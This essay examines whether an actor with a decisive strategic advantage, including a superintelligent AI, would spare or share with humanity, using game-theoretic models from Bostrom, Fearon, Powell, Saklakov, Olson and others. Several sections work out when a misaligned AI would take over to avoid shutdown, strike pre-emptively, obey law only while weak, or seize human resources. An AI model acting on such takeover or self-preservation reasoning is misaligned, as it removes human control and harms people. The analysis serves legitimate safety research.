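# Would an overwhelmingly powerful actor share what it has? The case for stable benevolence and the case against it

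## What does it mean to hold overwhelming power, and to share it?

Stable benevolence is the idea that an actor too strong for anyone to resist might leave other people their lives, resources or a say in decisions, as a settled policy and not only by luck. Arguments about it go back at least to Thucydides, the Greek historian of the fifth century BC. They took a new form when researchers began asking how an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than all of humanity would treat the people who built it.

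Suppose an actor can take everything there is, and the people living under it need only a tiny part of that to stay alive and live well. Would the actor leave them that part, given that it would lose almost nothing by doing so? One side thinks it probably would, since a secure and rich actor gains little from aggression and can be kind without giving up much. The other side replies that a tiny loss is still a loss, that an actor which needs no one has no reason to accept it, and that those who hold power use it mostly to keep power. Which side is right depends a good deal on how much power the actor has, who directs it, and what counts as sharing.

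### A lead that nobody can answer

The usual term for overwhelming power is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage". *Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) defines it as a lead in technology or other means large enough for its holder to dominate the whole world. Dominating the world takes more than the power to wreck it. The EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* suggests that domination may require safety from every existing or future attack. A state that could ruin all its rivals with nuclear weapons but had no defence against theirs would not meet that standard.

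*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the main features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. It doesn't have to be oppressive, since it could contain a great variety of people pursuing their own ends, much as a liberal state does.

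An actor that has the advantage may or may not go on to create the order called a singleton. The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not create one, though its lead may never have been decisive.

Bostrom's book also shows how an ordinary lead could become decisive. In one example, an AI project reaches human-level ability six months before its nearest rival. It takes nine more months to reach the "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself, and another three to reach an intelligence vastly greater than humanity's. The leader then finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover, and can use its lead to disable the rival for good. A six-month gap is plausible, since Bostrom estimates that the leader was between one and sixty months ahead of its nearest follower in six strategic technologies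 of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher. The example depends on progress speeding up sharply near the end. If progress took decades, he would expect several projects to advance side by side, possibly with none decisively ahead.

A singleton's character matters so much because there would be no remedy for a bad one. When an ordinary state turns bad, its neighbours may overtake or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can copy better-run countries. Bostrom points out that none of this works inside a bad singleton, and that surveillance and other security technologies might make one permanently stable.

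No present AI system holds such an advantage. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report (2026), current systems lacked the capabilities for a full loss of human control but were improving in relevant areas. That was in February, a while ago in this field, but even people who expect the danger soon describe it as still to come. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, defines AI takeover as AI systems deciding what happens on Earth in place of humans. In November, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026), he called it something like a coin flip if laboratories build as fast as they can. Two months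 earlier he had put a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years. Both figures are subjective, as the newspaper notes of his projection.

Christiano's definition covers only takeover by machines. A small group of people could use machines to do the same, so takeover in the wider sense means that AI systems or a small group seize effectively all power without the consent of everyone else.

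### Who would be deciding

Whether "the AI" would share is a different question for different kinds of AI.

A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. The international report, as quoted by ASIS International (2026), also includes conflict with the intentions of users or society. If a misaligned AI holds overwhelming power, the AI itself decides whether people keep anything. Such an AI could be hostile, but most of the argument concerns an indifferent one, which gives no weight, positive or negative, to the welfare of others. It harms people only when they are in its way or when it has a use for the matter they are made of.

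An obedient AI does whatever its controllers want. Seth Herd's essay *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion* calls this "personal intent alignment" and argues that people who discuss AI alignment often confuse it with the more ambitious goal of value alignment. If obedience works, the people giving the orders decide whether to share the AI's power. Herd considers this the approach's huge downside, because it leaves fallible and selfish humans in charge of immensely powerful systems.

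A value-aligned AI itself cares about people's good and may refuse orders that conflict with it. If developers got this right, the AI would share because it wanted to, though we would still need to ask whether its values would last and whose idea of the good it had learned. Herd thinks value alignment is better almost by definition but harder to achieve. The controllers of an obedient system can tell it to explain itself or shut down, so they can correct a first attempt that came out slightly wrong. He expects developers to try obedience first, partly for that reason. In a later essay, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he adds that the people making the choice want to retain control, which gives them an extra motive to believe in obedience. If he's right, the obedient case deserves at least as much attention as the misaligned one.

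### Four things that go by the name of sharing

An actor that "shares" might be doing any of four things. It might refrain from killing people. It might leave people the resources they already have or need. It might give them part of the wealth it produces. Or it might give up control, so that others have a vote, a veto, a court or an army that they can use against its wishes.

Giving up control differs in kind from sparing, feeding or enriching people. An actor that keeps control can stop doing those things at any time. Once it gives up control, other people have a part in deciding whether those benefits continue. An actor can therefore be lavish with everything else and still refuse to give up control. Keeping control also makes it safer for the actor to be generous, since it can take back any gift that turns out to threaten its position.

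The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, posted on the forum LessWrong, describes such an outcome as likely on the present course of AI development. Humanity survives and lives well, supported by superintelligent infrastructure, but has only a sliver of the reachable universe's matter. It never regains control, and no human could ever grow to match the AIs in charge, because that would take more matter than the sliver contains. The scenario requires AIs that endorse human welfare at least slightly. A commenter objected that even then people "don't get to choose" what they receive, which might be storage space for a brain scan.

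Even the refusal to kill is less clear-cut than it sounds. In the same discussion, the essay concedes that a sufficiently stingy superintelligence could let everyone now alive die, keep genetic data and internet archives, and restart humanity when convenient, in which case humanity would in some sense have survived.

### Three reasons to be kind

There seem to be three reasons a powerful actor might share. It might gain something in return or avoid a loss. It might care about the people concerned. Or it might be bound to share by a law, a treaty with an enforcer, or a constraint in its own design that it cannot remove.

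The claim that an actor cares about others concerns its preferences, so arguments about strategy cannot establish it. Whether a person cares depends on their psychology, and whether an AI cares depends on how its training went. Kindness that comes from caring is stable if the caring lasts. The claims that sharing benefits the actor, or that something constrains it to share, are about strategy, and "stable" means something different for each.

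If sharing benefits the powerful actor, it is stable when it is part of an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing its own strategy alone. Drivers who all keep to the right are in equilibrium, because anyone who switches sides alone will crash. An equilibrium doesn't have to be fair, so a master and a slave can be in one.

The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much an actor values next period's gain today. At 0.9, a gain of 100 next year is worth 90 now; patient actors have discount factors near 1. Suppose an actor gets 3 units each year from trading with a neighbour. If it robs the neighbour, it gets 5 units that year but only 1 unit in every later year, because the neighbour then resists and stops trading. With a discount factor of δ, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − δ) and robbery is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Trading is at least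 as good whenever δ is 0.5 or more, so a reasonably patient actor keeps trading.

If the neighbour can no longer resist or withdraw, the actor can collect 5 units every year. Robbery is then worth 5/(1 − δ), which is more than 3/(1 − δ) at every discount factor. Patience restrained the actor only because robbery led to a future loss, and overwhelming power can remove that loss. Anyone who claims that benevolence benefits a dominant actor has to identify another future loss, or show that robbing the neighbour would bring in less than leaving it alone.

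If something binds the actor, stability requires the constraint to hold even when the actor would gain by breaking it. This is hard to arrange for the holder of a decisive strategic advantage, who by definition can overpower any outside enforcer. A promise made before the actor gains that advantage runs into a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it.

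How much an actor has to care about others before it shares depends on how much it loses by sharing, which depends in turn on the shape of its preferences. Satiable preferences, like the wish for a comfortable house, can be almost completely satisfied with a limited amount of resources. With scope-sensitive preferences, like the wish to save as many lives as possible, each further unit of resources is worth as much as the last. If an actor with a billion units loses half of them, and its satisfaction follows the satiable formula x/(x + 1), where x is the number of units it has, it loses about a billionth of its satisfaction. If its satisfaction is instead proportional to x, it loses half.

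Small gifts, though, would take little from either actor. Let s be the fraction of the actor's long-run resources that would keep humanity alive and well. A scope-sensitive actor leaves humanity that share if it values humanity's survival at more than s times the value it places on everything it could have. If s is a billionth, two billionths of that value is enough. An indifferent agent places no value on humanity's survival, so it doesn't meet this condition however small s is. When s is tiny, very weak caring is enough, but the actor still needs to care a little or have some other reason to share.

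### Hume's weak creatures, and the Melians

In *Of Justice*, a section of his eighteenth-century *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume describes a nearly pure case of overwhelming power. He imagines rational creatures living among us who are so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He concludes that the laws of humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us at all, and they could own nothing against our will: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions."

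This conclusion follows from Hume's account of justice. He thinks the rules of property and promise have authority only because they are useful, and they have no use where the strong suffer no inconvenience from ignoring them. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the paragraph controversial and connects it with a condition of rough equality of power. Weakness alone seems a poor reason for a rational being to have no rights, so it's easy to see why readers balk. But the passage is useful for the question of benevolence whether or not Hume's view of rights is correct, because he removes both the fear of retaliation and the binding rules, leaving compassion, which he calls "the only check".

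His own examples give little reason to trust that check. He writes that Europeans imagined their superiority over the "Indians" put them in this position, and threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". By his account, the gap in power was partly imaginary even then.

In the same section, Hume also imagines a happier case, in which nature supplies everyone with whatever their "most voracious appetites" could want. Nobody would bother with property, and every other social virtue would flourish. This is close to the modern hope that a rich enough actor would be generous, but it assumes that the actor's wants can be satisfied. An actor with a use for every further galaxy would never reach the abundance Hume describes.

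The Athenians had made a harsher version of the argument from weakness at Melos. In 416 BC Athens, the leading naval power of Greece, sent 38 ships and some 3,000 heavy infantry against the small island, which had tried to stay neutral between Athens and Sparta. In Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, the Athenian envoys tell the Melians that questions of right arise only between equals in power. Otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". In another translation, which is even closer to Hume, the standard of justice "depends on the equality of power to compel". Hume and the envoys agree on that condition, but Hume is describing what the strong would owe the weak, which still includes a duty of gentleness, whereas the envoys claim that the strong will rule wherever they can.

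Even so, the Athenians first offered to let the Melians keep their land as tributary allies, and their envoys remarked that those who are moderate towards their inferiors succeed best on the whole. This would have left the Melians their lives and resources, but Athens would have collected tribute and held control. The Melians refused. Thucydides reports that after a siege, the Athenians killed all the grown men they took, sold the women and children as slaves, and settled 500 colonists on the island.

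Athens did not have a decisive strategic advantage when it confronted Melos, though people often read the episode as a lesson in what overwhelming power does. The Athenian envoys' arguments suggest they knew this. In Thucydides' account, they said they could not accept Melian neutrality because their subjects would take it for weakness, and they feared rebellious subjects more than Sparta. The Melians also appealed to Athens' safety, replying that Athens might fall one day and want the protection of fairness, and that attacking a neutral would turn other neutrals into enemies. An actor with no rival and no subject capable of revolt would not have the motive the envoys gave for crushing Melos, but it would also have no need to heed the Melians' warning.

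## Does a party that nobody can threaten have reason to attack?

The Athenian envoys at Melos attributed their attack to fear, mostly of their own subjects. Fear also explains plenty of other aggression between states. If the strong attack because they feel threatened, an actor that nobody can threaten ought to be less aggressive than an ordinary great power.

### Fewer motives, lower costs

When no authority stands above two states, one can make its neighbour less safe even by building weapons purely for defence. The neighbour arms in response, and either may attack because it expects an attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It requires two parties that can hurt each other, so the holder of a decisive strategic advantage can ignore it.

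A permanent lead also removes the motive for preventive war, in which a declining state attacks a rising one while it can still win. Rivalry disappears as a motive too. Great powers bully small countries to keep them out of a rival's camp or to impress third parties, and a dominant actor has no rival camp to worry about.

But dominance also removes the risks that an ordinary state faces when it attacks a neighbour for its land, such as dead soldiers, ruined cities and defeat. The hopeful argument therefore applies to actors that attack out of insecurity, but not to an actor that simply wants what the weak have. Whether such an actor attacks depends on how much it would gain compared with what it would lose, and both amounts may be very small.

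### War as a costly lottery

The standard tool for that comparison is the bargaining model of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) starts from the puzzle of why rational enemies fight at all, since wars destroy things and both sides should be able to find a settlement they prefer. In his example, two people can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

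Suppose the whole prize is worth 1, and the strong side wins it with probability p but loses c by fighting. War is then worth p − c to the strong side. It will accept any peace worth at least that much, so it will leave the weak side up to 1 − p + c. This result depends on three assumptions: that there is a true probability of victory, which rational parties know exists even if their estimates of it differ; that neither side likes gambling for its own sake; and that the parties can divide the prize or compensate each other with money.

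Some illustrative numbers, which are not Fearon's, show how little the strong side will leave the weak as it gets stronger. With p = 0.999 and c = 0.001, it will leave them up to 0.2% of the prize. With p = 1 and c at one trillionth, it will leave them up to one trillionth, or $100 out of a prize worth $100 trillion. The share gets this small only when the strong side is sure to win and would lose almost nothing in the fighting. If it is sure to win but would lose 5% of the prize, it will still leave the weak up to 5%.

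These figures are upper limits, and how much the weak actually get depends on which side can hold out for a better deal. In a simple game in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, which gives the other side exactly what it could expect from fighting. The side making the offer keeps everything saved by not fighting. If the strong side makes the offer and the weak side has no chance of winning, the offer is zero.

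So the model predicts peace between very unequal parties, but that peace may consist of the weak handing over everything. Powell shows that when both sides know all the relevant facts and power isn't shifting, a satisfied state always prefers conceding enough to satisfy a dissatisfied one over fighting it, however large the concession, as long as fighting would involve any loss. Athens offered Melos terms of roughly this kind. But if the strong side wants the matter that people are made of, they can't survive by surrendering.

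Fearon's model gives some support to the optimistic case, because its cost term c measures the cost of war relative to what the winner stands to gain. If an actor barely wants what the weak have, c is large even when the fighting would do it little damage. An actor with satiable preferences that already has most of a galaxy might not think the last inhabited planet worth any trouble. But a scope-sensitive actor would want the planet just as much however much it already had, so c would stay small.

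The same terms apply to the small share from the previous section. If victory is certain, an actor that cares nothing for humanity will still leave it a share s when s is smaller than c, because taking the share would use up more than it would gain. If humanity needs a billionth of everything, the actor does better to leave it alone when removing it would use up a millionth, but not when removing it would use up only a trillionth. An indifferent agent would therefore spare humanity only if doing so took less from it than the alternative, even if sparing humanity would take almost nothing, as people often say and may well be right about.

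### When the weak fight harder

Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that the side with fewer resources often improves its position relative to a stronger opponent. He argued that the poorer side has reason to put a larger share of its resources into the conflict. He thought this helped explain why politics redistributes income from the rich to the poor.

In *The Paradox of Power*, a contest function turns the efforts of the two sides into their shares of the prize. If the strong side puts in effort F₁ and the weak side F₂, the strong side gets

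F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ).

The odds are the ratio of the efforts raised to the power m, where m measures how decisive conflict is, or how far an advantage in effort becomes an advantage in the result. With efforts of 10 and 1, the odds are 10 to 1 at m = 1, so the strong side gets 91%. At m = 3 they are 1,000 to 1, and it gets 99.9%. At m = 0.5 it gets only 76%.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the poorer side can catch up. One side has 60 units of resources and the other has 40. Each divides its units between production and fighting. Everything they produce goes into a common pot, which the contest divides with m = 1. In equilibrium, each side spends 25 units on fighting, so the richer side produces 35 units and the poorer side 15. Each receives half of the total, or 25. The richer side started with 50% more resources but ended level with the poorer side, because it produced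 most of the pot and received only half.

Even a very poor side does surprisingly well in this version. With 1 unit against 99, it does best by putting everything into fighting. The rich side puts 9 units into fighting, because adding more would lose it more production than it would save, and the poor side gets a tenth of the remaining 90.

This result, which seems to favor the weak, assumes that a unit of effort is equally effective whichever side exerts it. But a decisive strategic advantage is typically a lead in technology, which makes the strong side's effort more effective. If each unit of that effort were a thousand times as effective, the efforts of 9 and 1 would give odds of 9,000 to 1, and the poor side's share would fall to about 0.01%. The richer side also gains relative to the poorer one once conflict is decisive enough, as Hirshleifer himself found.

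The paradox may also be less common among groups than between single opponents. *The paradox and non-paradox of power for groups* (Hausken, 2012) models strong and weak fighters who sort themselves into groups and compete both inside their group and against the others. A paradox of power arose only under particular conditions, including a limited range of decisiveness between groups, and Hausken describes the opposite outcome as more common. Humans facing a superintelligence would probably be in a worse position than the poor side in any of these models, because even fighting as hard as they could wouldn't make their weapons work.

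### Bargaining between humans and AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the bargaining model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can substitute for human labour across a wide range of the economy. He assumes that these systems have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are about as powerful as humans. In one example, a side has an even chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. War is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to it, so it fights only if it would otherwise get less than 40% of the resources.

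This gives both sides reason to settle, but Goldstein argues that the usual causes of peace might fail. First, the two sides may lack the information to judge who would win. In Fearon's $100 example, if each side is sure it will win, each values war at $80, and no division can satisfy both. States can normally judge each other from past wars and known weapons. There is no record of wars between humans and AI, and a score on a multiple-choice benchmark does not translate into a chance of victory. Goldstein also expects people to be overconfident. Some may be certain they would win and see no reason to bargain with machines.

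The balance of power between humans and AI would also be shifting. More computing power and data tend to make AI systems more capable, some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI systems. Humans could therefore expect the AI to demand better terms later. Some possible concessions would make the problem worse. Accepting an off switch would weaken the AI in every later negotiation, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken humans in the same way. Compromise on these issues is hard because they determine who will win the next dispute.

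Goldstein's last worry is that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes observe limits that each side expects the other to recognise, such as a river, a border or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. He models this as a coordination game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3 and the opponent gets nothing. Each side does best by matching the other, so it needs some reason to expect restraint before showing it. But AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, which makes it unclear what they would be protecting by sparing ours.

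Goldstein's proposed remedies include better measurement of AI capabilities, limits on how fast they grow, more trade, legal rights for AI systems, and perhaps a territory such as Antarctica for an AI state. They all aim to make bargaining work between parties of comparable strength. He deliberately leaves out systems dramatically stronger than humans, writing that strategic models don't apply to people stepping on ant-hills because the costs of conflict fall as the gap in power grows. Both the danger he describes and the reasons for peace belong to the period before anyone has a decisive strategic advantage. Once an AI has one, humans can no longer misjudge their chances, or at least their mistake no longer matters, and the AI has no need to settle with them.

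### An AI that wants to stay switched on

Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) is a more direct attempt to calculate when an AI would turn on people. The AI in this model earns a reward r in every period for doing its job. As long as humans remain in control, they have a fixed chance q in each period of shutting it down for good. (Saklakov writes this chance as p, which already stands for the chance of victory here.) The AI can also take over, which always succeeds and permanently removes the risk of shutdown. In the period when it takes over, the AI earns no reward and incurs a one-time penalty of C.

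With a discount factor of δ, the AI expects r/(1 − δ(1 − q)) from cooperating and δr/(1 − δ) − C from taking over. If r is 1, δ is 0.99 and the shutdown risk q is 0.01, cooperation is worth about 50.25 and takeover is worth 99 − C, so the AI takes over if C is below 48.75, or nearly 49 periods of reward. A less patient AI, with δ at 0.9 and a shutdown risk of 10%, takes over only if C is below about 3.74. An AI with δ at 0.5 and a shutdown risk of 50% wouldn't take over even if C were zero, because it values the period of reward it would lose more than the later rewards it would secure.

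Saklakov then considers how humans would respond. If they know that the AI would lose nothing by taking over, they have reason to shut it down first, so humans trusting the AI while it cooperates cannot be an equilibrium. A stable peace requires an AI that would be worse off after a takeover, for instance because its own values penalise harming people. Saklakov concludes that a sufficiently capable and far-sighted misaligned AI will confront humans by default, unless its design or outside controls give it a reason not to.

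The calculation supports the hopeful argument more than this conclusion suggests, because the AI's only motive in it is to avoid being switched off. If humans cannot shut the AI down (q = 0), its gain from takeover is −C − r, which is negative for any cost, so it has no reason to act against them. A small risk of shutdown may not give it a reason either. At δ = 0.99, a risk of one in ten thousand per period does not justify even a costless takeover, though it would for a slightly more patient AI.

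But the humans in the model don't use anything the AI wants. Suppose the AI's reward would rise by g per period if it took over the land, energy and materials that people were using. With q at zero, C and r at 1, and δ at 0.99, the gain from takeover becomes 99g − 2, which is positive once g exceeds about 2% of the AI's ordinary reward. The AI then attacks people who pose no threat to it, because a small permanent gain outweighs a modest one-time loss. Making the AI secure removes the motive Saklakov describes, but not the motive to take resources.

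The assumption that takeover always succeeds has the opposite effect. A real AI that might fail would have to weigh the risk of losing everything, which could keep it peaceful while failure remained likely. That risk would also give the AI a reason to wait until failure was no longer likely.

### Bees, jellyfish and plankton

Relations between species give some reason to expect unequal parties to live in peace. Very few of the strong and weak species that share the planet try to exterminate each other, and their peaceful relations seem to fall into three kinds. In mutualism, each side benefits the other. In avoidance, they might harm each other but do better by keeping apart. In indifference, the stronger side ignores the weaker.

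Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, even though the young would be easy prey. Zoologists suspect that the wolves keep other predators away while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. The gap in power is much larger between humans and bees, but people protect bees because they need the pollination. When jellyfish sting people, people mostly swim somewhere else. Few people think about plankton. Someone in 10,000 BC could have argued persuasively that humans would be a catastrophe for bees, jellyfish or plankton, and would probably have been wrong.

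Greater ability makes both extermination and its alternatives easier, so it seems that more power, by itself, shouldn't change the odds between extermination and peace. A weapon that could kill every jellyfish in the sea might also let a diver deal with only the one in front of him. People would employ ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could explain the job to them, and a superintelligence could explain things to us.

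The argument fails at that last step. Suppose the strong side loses *a* by avoiding the weak, loses *e* by eliminating them, and values the things they occupy at *v*. Elimination is the better choice when *v* + *a* is greater than *e*. As power grows, *a* and *e* may both shrink towards zero, but *v* doesn't have to shrink with them. If *v* is zero, the strong side might as well leave the weak alone. If *v* is positive, it eventually becomes the only thing that matters, so more power favours elimination whenever the strong side has a use for what the weak have.

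Plankton have survived human indifference largely because people haven't wanted the space they float in. People have been just as indifferent to rainforest species, which have fared much worse because people wanted their land. Most peaceful relations between species involve no serious competition, so their number is a poor guide to the odds of peace with an AI whose goals need matter and energy. Such an AI would compete with us for both.

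Avoidance is also weak because it often depends on the victim's ability to hit back. Desperate creatures fight hard, and each step towards destroying them tends to bring heavier losses than the one before. For this reason, criminal gangs divide up territory and rarely fight to the finish. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage can ignore the retaliation that deters gangs. Mutualism is more stable, provided that the strong side cannot easily replace what the weak side supplies. People protect bees for their pollination, and would have less reason to if a machine did it better. Whether humans would have anything comparable to offer depends on the value of their labour. Even if they did, mutualism may look a lot like domestication, with the stronger party deciding how the weaker one lives.

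### Compromise on the way up

Another argument for peace applies to AIs that are strong but not all-powerful. Taking over the world is risky, and an AI that is better than people at almost everything could instead sell its work, buy what it wants and become far richer than any human without breaking a law. It would trade with other AIs as well as with people, and all of them would benefit from rules against theft. Under those rules, humans could keep their property and pensions even after their labour had lost its value, as retired people do now. Their weakness would also protect them, since AIs would have no security reason to rob people who pose no threat.

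Economic models of unequal parties support part of this argument. They don't generally imply that the strong have to rob the weak, and people of very different abilities trade with each other every day. The argument works best when power grows gradually and remains divided, so that no AI can act without considering how others will respond. Its defenders concede that it may fail when one agent has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it is vastly stronger than everyone else combined.

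It could also fail earlier, in a world of many AIs. An AI might obey the law while it was too weak to break it, build up wealth and trust, and stop obeying later. Or the AIs might join forces, take the humans' property and divide it among themselves. Each AI's fear of becoming the next victim may not be enough to prevent this. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models three agents in an authoritarian state who share the spoils of office according to their power, and two of them can combine to remove the third. In the model, such a coalition can form even when both members rationally foresee that they will turn on each other after they succeed.

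This doesn't mean that coalitions against humans would be inevitable, or that AIs would naturally see themselves as one side. Law does protect weak people, at least where enough strong people want it upheld. The case for compromise seems fairly good for a long transition with many actors, but it is much less informative about what happens if the transition ends with a single winner.

### The rival that does not exist yet

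Dominance removes the motive for preventive war only if nobody can undo it. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, which might threaten the AI in charge even if the people themselves are no danger to it.

Powell works out when an expected shift in power leads to war now. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the weak side's chance of victory will rise by Δ in the next period and stay there. The weak side faces a commitment problem because it cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength to demand more. If the strong side is patient enough, it prefers to attack now whenever Δ(1 − d), its gain from fighting now instead of later, is greater than d, the share that fighting destroys.

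If war would destroy 20% of the prize, the weak side's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points before attacking is worthwhile. If it would destroy 1%, a rise of slightly more than 1 point is enough. If it would destroy a millionth, a chance of roughly one in a million that humans could later win is enough. The weak side's helplessness keeps this rise, Δ, small, which ought to reassure the strong side, but it also means war would destroy so little that a very small Δ is enough to make attacking worthwhile. This is the most serious objection to the idea that a dominant actor has no reason to attack because it has nothing to fear.

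A side can have this motive before either side is dominant. In Powell's model, the side about to lose ground wants to strike. An AI that is steadily overtaking humanity would normally rather wait, because its chances improve every month. It has reason to hurry if it expects humans to shut it down or a rival AI to overtake it, or if it suspects that humans see they are losing ground and plan to strike first. A large advantage for whoever attacks first strengthens the incentive to strike. Suppose attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f, being attacked first lowers it by f, and d is the share of the prize at risk of destruction. Powell finds that no division satisfies both sides once 2f(1 − d) exceeds d. If d is 10%, an f of about 6 percentage points is enough.

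A leader in a close race is in the most dangerous position. In the example from Bostrom's book, the leading AI project had three months to disable its rival for good. If it expected its chance of winning to drop from near certainty to one half after that, Δ would be 0.5, and a patient leader would strike unless the fighting destroyed at least a third of what was at stake. Some people used similar reasoning to urge the United States to attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had the atomic bomb. A leader that attacked for this reason might have no wish to harm anyone, and might intend to be generous as soon as it was safe.

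After the race is over, an actor still has to pay to keep watch. Powell points out that a state may prefer war if deterring an enemy forever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. At a discount factor of 0.99, a guard that costs 1 unit in every period costs 100 units in present value, so removing the need for a guard is worth up to that much. For a more patient actor, with a discount factor of 0.999, it is worth up to 1,000 units. Patience therefore gives an actor more reason to get rid of the weak, although it kept the robber honest in the example of the trading neighbours.

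But a dominant actor could stop people from building a rival without killing them. It could dismantle their laboratories, ration their computers and monitor what they do, and the technology that made killing them easy would probably make monitoring them easy too. It could enforce these limits itself, so it wouldn't need to rely on promises. It could safely let humans keep their lives and a good deal of wealth, but not control the means of challenging it. It would have a security reason to kill them only if monitoring them took more resources than killing them.

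## Does it pay the strong to keep the weak productive?

A dominant actor that neither fears people nor cares about them might still keep them alive because it can take some of what they produce. In the earlier example of the trading neighbour, robbing a helpless victim beat trading at every level of patience, but only because the victim went on producing 5 units a year for someone else. People who expect to lose everything usually produce much less.

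### Roving and stationary bandits

The economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this observation. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson 1993) traces the idea to a book about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his people heavily, yet most of them apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits he fought. Their preference seems odd, since the bandits would soon have left, while Feng stayed and kept taking from them.

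A roving bandit takes all he can carry, since he has no stake in what the place produces next year. His victims then have little reason to grow or build anything worth stealing, so bandits and victims both end up poor. A bandit who seizes a territory and keeps other bandits out can instead take a regular share of what people produce. Because they keep the rest, they produce more, and he ends up with more than he could get by plundering. He also has reason to stop anyone from killing or maiming his taxpayers.

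Suppose a ruler's subjects would produce 100 units a year untaxed, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. At a rate of 100% they produce nothing, so he gets nothing. At 80% they produce 20 and he gets 16. At 50% they produce 50 and he gets 25, the most he can get. A purely selfish ruler would therefore set the tax at 50%, and his subjects would keep 25 of the 100 units they could have produced untaxed.

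Olson says that such a ruler has an encompassing interest in his domain, meaning a stake in his subjects' output so large that he would lose by plundering everything. The stake also gives him a reason to supply public goods such as order, roads and courts. If he collects a third of any rise in national income, he will keep spending on these goods until the last unit he spends raises income by only three units. He would build a road that costs 10 and adds 40 to the country's income, because his third of the gain is about 13. He wouldn't build one that costs the same and adds 20, even though the country would be better off with it. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, formalized the argument and reached the same conclusion, that a monopoly over crime both limits the ruler's theft and makes him pay for public goods.

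All of this depends on the ruler expecting to stay in power. A ruler who thinks only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year. If a farm is worth 100 and yields 8 in tax each year, even a ruler who values future income as much as present income gains more by seizing it unless he expects to rule for more than twelve and a half years. Olson writes that a ruler with no reason to consider the future has the incentives of a roving bandit and becomes one, and he suggests that this gives subjects good reason to sincerely wish their king a long life.

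This seems at first to support the case for stable benevolence. Fear of a coup or an invasion shortens a ruler's horizon, but an actor with a decisive strategic advantage would have neither to fear, so it would be more secure than any stationary bandit before it.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao were not. Both men had an enormous stake in their countries' output, yet both presided over famines that killed millions of the people who produced it. A profit-maximising ruler would have tried to avoid those famines because they killed taxpayers. The objection may have less force against an AI, since one with a single open-ended goal might be closer to a pure maximiser than any human ruler has been. But a pure maximiser would keep its subjects only while no alternative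 served its goal better.

### One protection removed at a time

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies this kind of reasoning to a misaligned superintelligence. The AI in his model is indifferent and wants resources. For example, it might want to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that humans own. Thompson starts with humans who can still defend themselves, then weakens their position in three steps.

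At the start, humans can punish the AI. The AI moves first, and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans either do nothing or spend resources to recover the zinc and punish the AI, perhaps with a fine or a cap on its electricity. The AI gets the most from a theft that goes unpunished, less from trade, and the least from a theft that humans punish. The humans do best if it trades. If they would lose 10 units by letting a theft pass and 6 by punishing it, they will punish it. The AI foresees this, so it trades. If they would lose 15 by punishing it, they will let the theft pass, so the AI steals. An indifferent AI can therefore obey the law perfectly, but only where humans would lose less by punishing a crime than by letting it pass. Thompson accepts that people might tolerate some theft by AIs, much as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too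 much.

He then makes the AI too strong to punish but surrounds it with equally strong rivals, each controlling its own area. The game now repeats forever. In each period the local AI moves first and can trade, steal everything or skim, which means taking less than everything. The humans can stay, try to punish it, which is useless, or flee to a rival with part of their productive capacity. Stealing everything earns the AI the most in a single period, followed by skimming and then by holding a territory that people have fled. Trade earns the least because the AI has to pay. The humans leave for good if the AI ever steals everything, so it skims to keep them if it is patient and otherwise steals everything once and loses them.

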